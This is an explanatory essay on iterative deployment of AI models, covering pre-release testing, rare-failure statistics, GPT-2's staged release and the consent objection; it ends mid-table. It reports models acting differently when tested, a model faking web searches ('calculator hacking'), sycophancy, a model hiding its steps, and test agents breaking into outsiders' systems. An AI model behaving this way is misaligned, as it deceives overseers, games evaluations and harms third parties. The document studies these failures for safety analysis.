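# Iterative deployment of AI models: what release to real users reveals that testing beforehand does not

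## What iterative deployment is, and what a test can sample

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using what developers learn from each release to correct the next. The steps may be successive models, or one model released to larger and larger groups of people. The companies that build these systems defend the practice as a safety method, arguing that no test can cover everything that millions of people will ask for. Critics answer that it shifts testing and its harms onto people who never agreed to take part, and that some failures leave no chance to correct anything afterwards. Much of the dispute depends on the facts about which failures a developer can find before release and which appear only once people use the system for their own purposes.

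Most of the systems at issue are large language models. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word from an enormous body of text. The second adjusts it towards good answers and away from harmful ones. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so developers learn what a model does by trying it out. The same request can also bring different replies, because the model picks each word from a range of likely ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that a model which refuses a dangerous request on most attempts will sometimes give useful instructions if someone repeats the request often enough. Testers therefore see only a sample of a model's possible replies and have to infer the rest.

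### The path to the public

An offline evaluation is any test that a developer runs on a model before or apart from real use. Live exposure begins when people use the model for their own purposes, whether they are a few partners or the whole public. Developers differ in how they order the stages in between, and small updates often skip some. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account of one company's routine. OpenAI published it after it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT.

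Automated tests come first, before any outsider uses the model. Staff score the model's answers to fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and general conversation as a proxy for usefulness. Other sets cover requests from malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A bad score does not always stop a launch. In 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confident invention) and deception mostly to track progress over time, while the tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users.

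Then people try the model by hand. At OpenAI, experienced staff spend hours talking with each candidate, in what they call "vibe checks", to look for faults of tone and judgement that scores don't capture. In red-teaming, paid or invited testers try to make the model misbehave before outsiders do. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. Red-teamers, who know what the work involves, learn how badly a model can behave under pressure, but little about how often an ordinary user would meet the same behaviour.

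Trusted testers are the first people to use the model for their own purposes. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), GPT-3 and its successor series InstructGPT both began as private betas, and the company tested long-form text generation with a few customers before allowing it more widely. These testers asked for access, but the people who read the text they produced may not have known that a model was involved.

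Internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use an unreleased model for real work, shows how the model handles longer and messier tasks. It matters most for agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, could draw on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The employees and anyone whose systems the agent can reach are the first exposed to its risks. Employees are also a poor sample of the public, since they know far more about AI than most users and ask for different things.

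A developer can still cancel a release at this stage with little harm to outsiders. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which too often departed from its instructions and did not always disclose the steps it took.

Members of the public first receive a new version in the A/B test, in which the developer gives it to a random share of users and compares measurements with those from the old version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and patterns of use. These measurements are all averages. The users are chosen at random and have not volunteered, though OpenAI said in 2025 that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase.

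After that the developer widens access, sometimes in stages, deciding between them whether to continue, pause or withdraw. The stages can depend on subscription price and region. OpenAI introduced its "dots", personal agents that stay on and act without a prompt, in September 2026 for its Pro plan and some business plans. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that in December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to Pro users in Europe. A developer can choose such an order because of sales or computing capacity as easily as out of caution, so a gradual rollout is weak evidence that anyone looked for faults between stages.

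Some intervals are also very short. OpenAI began the rollout of its faulty GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early use for two days and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday they began a rollback (a return to the earlier version), which took about 24 hours. The developer keeps learning after full release, but by then every user is exposed.

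Tech Policy Press' *Reconciling Agile Development with AI Safety* lists testing before deployment among the practices in two US federal guidance documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the risk management framework of the standards agency NIST. How much assurance such testing can give depends partly on how many trials the testers run.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

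Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs independently in each conversation with probability p, the chance that it appears in none of n test conversations is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs this to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very nearly −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Conversely, if n trials turn up no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand clean trials, the failure could still occur as often as once in every 333 conversations.

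Deployment simulation feeds past users' conversations to an unreleased model and counts how often its next reply is bad. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would need 30 million conversations.

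Live use is much larger in scale than testing. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat. Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 messages each. Assuming about five user messages per conversation, each user has about five conversations a week, and 1.2 billion users have about 6 billion. The table applies the formula to a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The shares of users in the A/B tests are illustrative.

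| Setting | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Deployment simulation | 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| A/B test, 0.1% of users for a week | 6 million | 0.6 | 45% |
| A/B test, 1% of users for a week | 60 million | 6 | 99.8% |
| All users for a week | 6 billion | 600 | practically 100% |

Six hundred failures a week is about one every 17 minutes. Even if each user had only one conversation a week, there would still be 120 failures. The number can also rise without the model getting worse. Between July 2025 and December 2026 the number of weekly users grew by about 70%, so a constant failure rate would have produced about 70% more failures.

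### Three reasons a test misses a failure

The formula assumes that test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. To see what happens when they don't, we can write the failure rate as p = q × f, where q is the share of conversations containing the kind of request that can set off the failure and f is the chance that the model fails given such a request. In the example, q might be one in 1,000 and f one in 10,000. A test has its own values, q′ and f′, and its chance of showing the failure is 1 − (1 − q′f′)^n. A test can therefore miss the failure because n, q′ or f′ is too small.

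Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, say that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. They point out that, because of this gap alone, a small beta test can look safe when a full release would be dangerous, even if both groups of users ask the same mix of questions.

Their remedy is to get more information from each query by estimating the probability p that it brings out the bad behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and study the queries that score highest. Among these, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of all queries scoring above ψ, falls roughly in a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. To forecast the worst query among n, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ.

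They tested this on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which is useful but coarse. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to 6 billion means extrapolating across nearly seven orders of magnitude, and the experiments covered at most about three. The method also works only for behaviours that somebody has already thought to look for.

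If a test uses the wrong kind of input, q′ can be zero, and then no number of trials helps. In its 2022 account, OpenAI wrote that academic test sets fell short of real use because many posed multiple-choice questions, some measured a single narrow bias, and the prompts differed in style from what people typed. Williams and colleagues make a similar complaint about more recent suites of handwritten, synthetic and deliberately adversarial prompts. Length of use also differs, since even sixty million conversations from a one-week A/B test include nobody who has talked to the new version every day for six months.

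Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can bring q′ closer to q, though not if use changes later. Attackers' requests are even harder to sample because attackers change them after each refusal, whereas the study's machine-generated queries came from one fixed source.

But a test can be good without resembling real use. Testers who suspect what triggers a failure can include that trigger in every prompt, which makes q′ equal to 1. In the example, they would then need 3/f, or 30,000 trials, whereas a random sample of conversations would have to contain 30 million. This is the argument for red-teaming, and the reason Williams and colleagues still want adversarial tests for catastrophic failures. However, such a test doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, and it works only if someone suspects the right trigger.

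**A model may behave differently when tested**, so f′ can differ from f even if the requests are perfectly chosen. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, for instance from exam-style questions. Williams and colleagues found signs of it far more often in conventional tests than in production traffic, the conversations and tasks that a released model handles for its users. If a model misbehaves only when it sees no signs of a test, f′ is zero, and a larger test only increases confidence in that wrong estimate, so the test has to be more realistic instead.

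### Occurrence and detection

The developer learns nothing from six hundred failures a week unless somebody notices one. Let d be the chance that a failure reaches a person who recognises it as a failure. If d is one in 1,000, the first recognised case comes after less than two weeks on average. If d is one in 100,000, it takes more than three years, and close to 100,000 failures happen in that time.

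The value of d depends on the failure. A user who gets an absurd answer may complain. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI found a fault it named "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had carried out a search. Users who got the right sum had little reason to object. Flattery is even less likely to draw complaints, because the people who receive it tend to approve. OpenAI wrote that users in the A/B test of its April 2025 update seemed to like how the model behaved, and that the test's measurements did not show the problem in enough detail. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off.

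Developers can also search production traffic, but this is also sampling, so the same formula applies. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations had about a 12% chance of appearing at least once among them, hardly better than in a simulation of similar size.

Developers also examine only a selection of conversations. For privacy and technical reasons, Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. Automated graders (language models instructed to look for particular faults) then labelled the rest, so the accuracy of the measured rates depends on the graders. To detect deception, the graders often need the model's written reasoning to reveal its intent, and the researchers warn that it may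 not continue to do so. OpenAI had met a related difficulty by 2022. It had designed its detection for the kinds of misuse it expected, and other kinds occurred in numbers it had not foreseen.

Live use therefore has a clear advantage for failures that are rare and conspicuous. For failures that are common and agreeable to the user, a test that asks the right question may find in an afternoon what millions of conversations leave unremarked. It makes sense, then, to sort failures into classes alike in cause and in how they come to light. Five have a substantial record both in testing and in live use:

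- **Everyday misbehaviour:** faults in ordinary conversations, such as a false account of what the model has just done.
- **Flattery and emotional dependence:** replies that please users at the time and harm some of them over weeks or months.
- **Jailbreaks:** ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, which one person may discover and many others copy.
- **Misuse:** harmful ends, from spam to propaganda, for which people use a model that works as designed.
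- **Agents that exceed their instructions:** actions that a model with access to tools takes without anyone's permission.

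## The developers' case for learning from release

Developers who release in steps argue that people will run into failures under any policy, and that it is better to do so early, with weak systems, while someone can still fix them. OpenAI has defended versions of this position since 2019. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called gradual release "the best way to make an AI system safe" in *Reflections*.

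Developers who favor iterative deployment argue that nobody can list in advance what hundreds of millions of people will do with a general-purpose system. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the faults that its developer overlooked will do limited damage, and the developer can correct them before building something more powerful. Schools, employers and lawmakers can get used to the technology while its abilities are still modest, and the developer can use what it sees in live use to write better tests for the next model. In their view, a company that keeps its model in the laboratory misses these benefits, deprives people of something useful, and may not prevent any harm, because other companies can build the same thing.

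A reader could accept some of these claims and reject others, since they need different kinds of support.

| Claim | Kind | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee real use | Empirical | The failures that matter escape any test a developer could reasonably have run |
| Small steps keep each error small | Empirical | Danger rises smoothly from model to model, and a correction comes before many people meet the fault |
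| Society needs time to adapt | Part empirical, part value judgement | Release gives people time instead of hurrying the next model along, and what they learn is worth the disturbance |
| Evidence from release improves the next tests | Empirical | Lessons carry over to the next model, and no safer method would have taught them |
| Withholding has costs of its own | Mostly value judgement | Benefits to users outweigh harm to others; the empirical part is that competitors would release something similar anyway |

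### GPT-2, in four sizes

OpenAI first tried the idea with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and publish a much smaller one. OpenAI feared that people would use the large model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to gain time.

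Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language processing had mostly reacted badly to the decision. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company against the widespread assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

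In May, OpenAI settled on the name "staged release" for its practice of publishing a family of models one at a time and assessing the effects after each. The table's last column shows how credible people found each model's text in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
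| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Cornell was one of four research partners that OpenAI allowed to study the larger models before their public release. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported an early result, that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. The result made OpenAI more cautious. The later survey had the opposite effect because it found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters added so little credibility. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cited the small difference as a reason to publish the full model.

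Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a narrower body of text) to write propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated that a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy in practical use.

OpenAI also looked for misuse by real people. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted possible abusers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skill, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but no sign that the people talking could carry it out. They cautioned that state agencies and sophisticated criminals do not plan on public forums, and they knew that several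 governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Because the chance of noticing misuse by the abusers with the most resources was close to zero, the absence of visible misuse is weak evidence about them.

Most of what OpenAI learned came from studies that did not require public release. The credibility survey, the propaganda experiment and the detector were all offline evaluations, and partners could work on the full model while the public could not. Public use mainly taught OpenAI about benefits, such as code-completion tools, and let it look for misuse, of which it saw little. The GPT-2 record is therefore good evidence for delaying a model's release and sharing it with outsiders in the meantime, but much weaker evidence that only the public can reveal what is wrong with a model.

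By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues mention a student in Munich who replicated the model and decided, after talking to other researchers, not to publish it. A group at Brown University published a similar model about six months after OpenAI's announcement, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's delay therefore gained some time, though not much.

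Staged release has other weaknesses. A developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI could control only whether to publish the next size. A model can also leak before its planned release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the model later, but the model leaked 12 days afterwards. Whoever chooses the early users also limits what they can find, and OpenAI chose GPT-2's partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because auditors might otherwise fear losing their access if they reported unflattering results.

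### From a file to a service

In June 2020 OpenAI stopped handing over its leading models and began running them on its own computers, with outside developers sending requests through an interface called an API. This changed the argument for learning from release, because the company could now see how customers used a model, limit how much they used it, and cut off abusers. It had not been able to do any of this with GPT-2.

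In March 2022, after two years of running its GPT-3 service, OpenAI published a post on the lessons it had learned. It claimed that deployment had taught it "far more" about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and its main evidence was the unexpected misuse of the service. OpenAI also described how it applied the lessons. To fill the gaps in academic tests, it built new measures of toxic output and classifiers that detect hate speech, harassment, self-harm and other forbidden content. It then used the classifiers to remove such material from the data on which it trained later models. This is the best-documented part of the developers' case because readers can trace an observation in use to a change in the next system.

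The same post also describes a problem, toxic training text, that OpenAI could have recognized without releasing the model to customers. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project. A developer could learn some lessons of deployment beforehand by taking the coming release seriously.

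OpenAI believed its approach had reduced harm "compared to a more hands-off approach", which is probably true, but few critics recommend being hands-off. They would compare it with the same service released after longer testing or to fewer customers, and the post contains no evidence on either comparison. OpenAI did not claim that every developer should copy its method.

The post reports that customers much preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3, although the research behind it was aimed at safety rather than sales. But OpenAI warned that safety and commercial success would not always coincide. Automated copywriting, for example, can help the person who uses it while filling the internet with poor text, so customer satisfaction doesn't show that other people benefit.

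### Rehearsing for more powerful systems

In 2023 Altman extended the argument from the misuse of existing products to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI described as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company should release less powerful versions first to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. Altman added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without practical experience very difficult. A gradual transition would also let people and institutions work out what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low.

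Altman's argument for release concerns society as well as engineering, and it rests partly on values. He expected wider use to bring more research, more ideas and less concentrated power. Someone who fears misuse more than concentrated power could agree with all his predictions and still want slower release.

Altman also said OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance because releases empowered malicious people or accelerated an unsafe race. He did not say how to tell when that point had been reached, but he called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release, or withdraw one.

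OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) states the first claim simply: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI still considered testing before release necessary. It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and the public release, and it expected later models might need longer.

How much testing is enough remained an open question. After a hearing in May 2023, a member of the US Senate Judiciary Committee asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman (2023) replied that OpenAI was constantly refining its process and offered a "snapshot" of its current approach, including a wide range of evaluations. This fits his theory, because no list of tests stays complete if use keeps revealing new failures. But a constantly changing process makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a given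 model should have been held back.

### The discontinuous world and the continuous one

OpenAI gave its fullest case for learning from release in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In this "continuous" world, each system resembles the next, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had previously pictured AGI as a sudden event, in which systems that had only solved toy problems would become able to change the world. In that "discontinuous" world, today's systems offer little practice for AGI, and it is sensible to treat them with far more caution than they seem to need.

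The argument holds if a model's dangers rise smoothly along with its general ability, but they may not. A safeguard could work on every model up to a certain level of skill and fail on the next, after experience with the earlier models had led the developer to trust it. Thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* makes an objection of this sort and lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that already looked like jumps. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors.

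A small step in capability can also reach an enormous number of people. ChatGPT went from a demonstration to a product with 300 million weekly users in about two years. Keeping errors small requires gradual growth in access as well as in capability, but OpenAI's contrast between two worlds concerns only capability.

Release can also change how fast the next system arrives. thezvi argued that ChatGPT's main effects were to bring a lot of money and attention to the whole field and to turn OpenAI into a product company. If so, the release gave the public time to adapt but also brought the next system sooner. It is hard to say which effect was larger, but the adaptation argument holds only if the public gained more time than it lost.

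OpenAI acknowledged several limits to its case. In the March 2025 post it wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, it might confine the model to secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had made. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* considers a future in which superintelligence spreads too fast for society to adapt in the "normal way", in which case the third claim fails. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that failures of a long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows that this referred to limited use inside the company, which does not require public release.

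In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and "the industry standard". Other developers were releasing models in stages as early as 2019, when the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did so with their text generator GROVER. But that many developers do this does not mean they share the same reasons, because a company whose rivals release a new model every few months will tend to do the same whatever it believes about safety.

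### Brundage's objection

The March 2025 post used GPT-2 as its example of the old way of thinking, in which expecting AGI to arrive suddenly led to excessive caution. Within days, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, publicly accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, though he approved of most of the post. As Nolan reported, he wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said that nothing about the decision depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

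Brundage was not a neutral witness, since he had signed the GPT-2 announcement and the 2019 report and was first author of the 2022 lessons post. Still, the documents of the time mostly support him. The February 2019 announcement gives misuse as the reason for holding back the model and does not mention AGI. He is less accurate about the continuity. In February OpenAI published a small model, withheld the large one and promised to discuss the matter again in six months, but it did not announce a staged release until May. MIT Technology Review (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance, and the company seems to have worked out the method as it went along.

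His larger worry was about the burden of proof. He thought the post encouraged a view in which concerns count as alarmist and only "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" would justify a delay. Even if GPT-2 caused no visible harm, that would not show that withholding it was a mistake, because OpenAI did not know in February 2019 what would happen. Judging every precaution by whether harm followed would make the ones that worked look as foolish as the needless ones. thezvi similarly argued that the worry looks silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of going step by step was to test it while OpenAI could still stop.

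OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Its post now says that the company "initially" did not release GPT-2. That word is missing from the passage as thezvi quoted it, so OpenAI probably corrected the text at some point. In *Our principles*, which Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) covered in April 2026, Altman wrote that the fear about GPT-2 was a "misplaced worry" but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He concedes Brundage's historical point by treating GPT-2 as the origin of the policy instead of its opposite. He concedes less on the burden of proof, because he still judges the caution by how things turned out. He also leaves room for a change of course, since The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reported his suggestion that OpenAI may eventually have to weigh giving people powerful tools against making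 society more resilient.

### What would make the argument succeed

A rough calculation shows what has to be true for release to be better than further testing. Suppose a new model has a fault that causes F failures a week, each doing an average harm c, and that D weeks pass between release and correction. The total harm is c × F × D. The developer could instead test for another T weeks, with a chance t of finding the fault, while users go without an improvement worth B a week. The delay prevents t × c × F × D of harm on average and costs B × T. Counting only these two things, immediate release is better if

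t × c × F × D < B × T.

The failure in the previous section happens 600 times a week among 1.2 billion users, so it will happen 1,200 times if the developer corrects it after two weeks. Four more weeks of testing with a 10% chance of finding the fault would prevent 120 of those failures on average, but everyone would wait a month longer for a better product. Unless the failures are severe, most people would release without the extra testing. If a one-day check were certain to find the fault, it would prevent all 1,200 failures and delay release by only a day, so skipping it would be hard to defend.

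The developers' case therefore requires a low t, meaning that extra testing, including private trials with outsiders, had little chance of finding the failure. It is not enough that testers missed it. OpenAI's point that nobody can foresee every use doesn't settle this, because what matters is whether anybody had reason to look for the particular failures that did the harm. The failures caused by GPT-3's unfiltered training data don't meet this condition, while the forms of misuse that surprised OpenAI more plausibly do.

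Release must also reveal the failure quickly and lead to a correction, so that D is short. This is much easier with a hosted service, because the developer can withdraw a version from everyone, though only after somebody has recognised the fault. If people have already downloaded the model, a correction may never reach every copy, however early the developer learns of the problem.

The harm in the meantime must also be acceptable, which measurement alone cannot decide. B should count only the improvement over the model that users already have, which is often modest compared with the value of AI in general. The formula also adds up gains and losses as though they fell on the same people, but someone who receives a fraudulent message may never have used the system that wrote it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that societies must find democratic ways to decide such trade-offs, although the company still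 decides when to release. If a single failure could do irreparable damage, c may be so large that the harm is unacceptable even when D is very short.

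## The objection that the public is made the test subject

Critics of iterative deployment often begin by objecting that a sum of harms and benefits leaves out who receives each. They can accept that companies learn from release and still object that the people a company learns from never agreed to take part, that some of the people it harms have never used the product, and that the company keeps most of the value of what it learns. Some add that calling a launch an experiment gives a company an excuse to skip tests it could have run.

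### What users agree to

In 2023 Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher of science at the Florida Institute of Technology, asked in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* why companies like OpenAI may use "all of us as guinea pigs without our consent". He was responding to Altman, who had just told a conference of developers that gradual iterative deployment was the best way to address AI's safety problems. Mizrahi called the phrase empty because releasing a faulty product repeatedly does not fix it. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had already described faults that it found in use and corrected in later models, but his complaint about consent doesn't depend on that criticism. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also said that humanity had become a guinea pig in a large experiment and questioned the lack of independent oversight, according to Radar Digital's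 *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026).

Companies can reply that users accept terms of use and may leave whenever they like. The strength of this reply depends on what the terms cover. A person who opens a chatbot may be letting the company train on their conversations, letting it assign them a test version at random, and using a model with undiscovered faults. The choice companies offer is mostly about training. Since 2025 Anthropic has let users of its Free, Pro and Max plans decide whether their chats with Claude may train its models, and it keeps the data of those who agree for five years. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the switch shown to existing users was on by default, which gathers agreement from people who never thought about it. A user who turns the switch off still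 gets each new model, with its faults, when Anthropic releases it.

The opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised in 2025 comes closer to real consent. But relying on volunteers makes the test group less representative of the people who will use the product. People who volunteer to try unfinished software are probably more experienced and more forgiving than the public, so a fault that mainly hurts lonely or credulous users may never appear among them.

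Consent also has to be informed. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel points out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that the information a rational person would need is sometimes unavailable for a new technology. By contrast, volunteers in a drug trial usually know at least which effects are possible, if not how likely they are. Anthropic acknowledged such gaps in its knowledge in October 2026, in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It warned investors that it might discover some of a model's capabilities only after deployment, and that regular use could affect mental health and cognitive development in ways "not yet fully understood", as Luke Barnes reported in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

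Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence that Anthropic expects any particular harm. It is better evidence that the company considers it normal to discover problems after release. Anthropic could tell new users this just as plainly when they sign up, and users can reasonably agree to an unknown risk if they are told that it is unknown.

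### People outside the terms

Terms of use bind only the people who accept them, but AI models can also affect others. Users have put strangers' faces into fake videos with OpenAI's Sora 2 and into sexualised images with xAI's Grok. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of other outsiders. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) asks who is accountable in such a case. Here the objection applies to more than release, because a company could expose outsiders in this way without selling the agent.

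Van de Poel notes that it may be impossible to identify everyone whose consent would be needed, and that giving each person a right of refusal would let one person block a technology however much others stood to gain. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had suggested that a group might consent on behalf of many people with similar interests and risks. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would bring back the veto, and that it is doubtful whether a majority decision is still informed consent. He would replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, together with protections for people the majority might sacrifice.

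Developers protect outsiders by forbidding harmful uses, screening requests and closing abusers' accounts, which does more for an outsider than a consent form would. But the developer decides how strict these safeguards are. Strict ones also refuse some legitimate requests, which annoys paying customers. The outsiders they protect usually aren't customers, so they can't put pressure on the developer by cancelling an account.

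### Who keeps the gains

Barnes, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects to the role of ordinary users in Anthropic's business. In its prospectus, Anthropic called consumers a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. He argues that these users spread a product whose effects on them the company doesn't yet understand. Relatives of some users have sued chatbot companies over self-harm, but a court can award them money only after the harm has happened.

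The company also owns the records of what went wrong and uses them to improve its next product. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research on people, requires researchers to publish their results. Van de Poel found no equivalent for this duty when he adapted medical ethics to technology. That seems a serious omission for AI, because other developers could avoid a fault if they knew about it. OpenAI has published several frank accounts of its failures, but it chose which failures to describe and how much to say.

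The developer and its investors also bear costs, though. Barnes reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, even though its revenue had grown by 1,300% in a year. Investors are therefore paying for much of what users receive, and many users pay nothing. Anthropic also warned that it might have to withdraw or retrain a released model at significant expense, so it bears part of the cost of its own mistakes. But investors chose their risk and hope to make money from it, unlike a stranger who receives a fraudulent message.

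### Skipping a test and calling it learning

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, said companies rushing out generative AI were "experimenting in the wild" instead of taking time to reduce the risks before deployment. Her criticism is narrower than Mizrahi's and harder to answer. She could accept that some faults appear only in use and still object that companies use this fact to excuse faults that ordinary testing would have found. Brundage's worry about the burden of proof is similar.

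Altman's reply, given in a 2025 interview, is that the risks are real and that the only way to address them properly is "to ship product and learn". The claim that this is the only way is plausible for forms of misuse that nobody had imagined, but it doesn't hold for the toxic text left in GPT-3's training data or the change in manner that testers had sensed in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Delaying a release also harms everyone who would have benefited from it. In October 2026, a contributor to Observer tried to limit this harm by proposing that laboratories keep building more capable models as fast as they like, but release each one to the public only after it passes a thorough evaluation. This addresses the fear of falling behind in research, but users would still have to wait. It also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which was harmed by a model that was still being tested.

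### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel is a useful judge of this objection because he shares the developers' main premise. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks, and he doubts that anyone can foresee enough about such technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown. By the time the effects are known, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. David Collingridge described this "control dilemma" in 1980. Trying harder to predict helps only a little, and it can draw attention to thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as tiny robots that consume the planet. Van de Poel therefore favours gradual introduction with monitoring and correction, following the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted social reform to proceed by small experiments.

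But if a launch is an experiment on people, he argues, the ethics of experiments on people should apply to it in some form. He compared three codes for medical and other human research: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. He sorted their articles under the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and being just. He then rewrote the duties as sixteen conditions for cases in which nobody can list the subjects or the risks. The table compares shortened versions of these conditions with the launch of a typical chatbot that runs on its developer's computers.

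| Condition | Typical chatbot launch |
|---|---|
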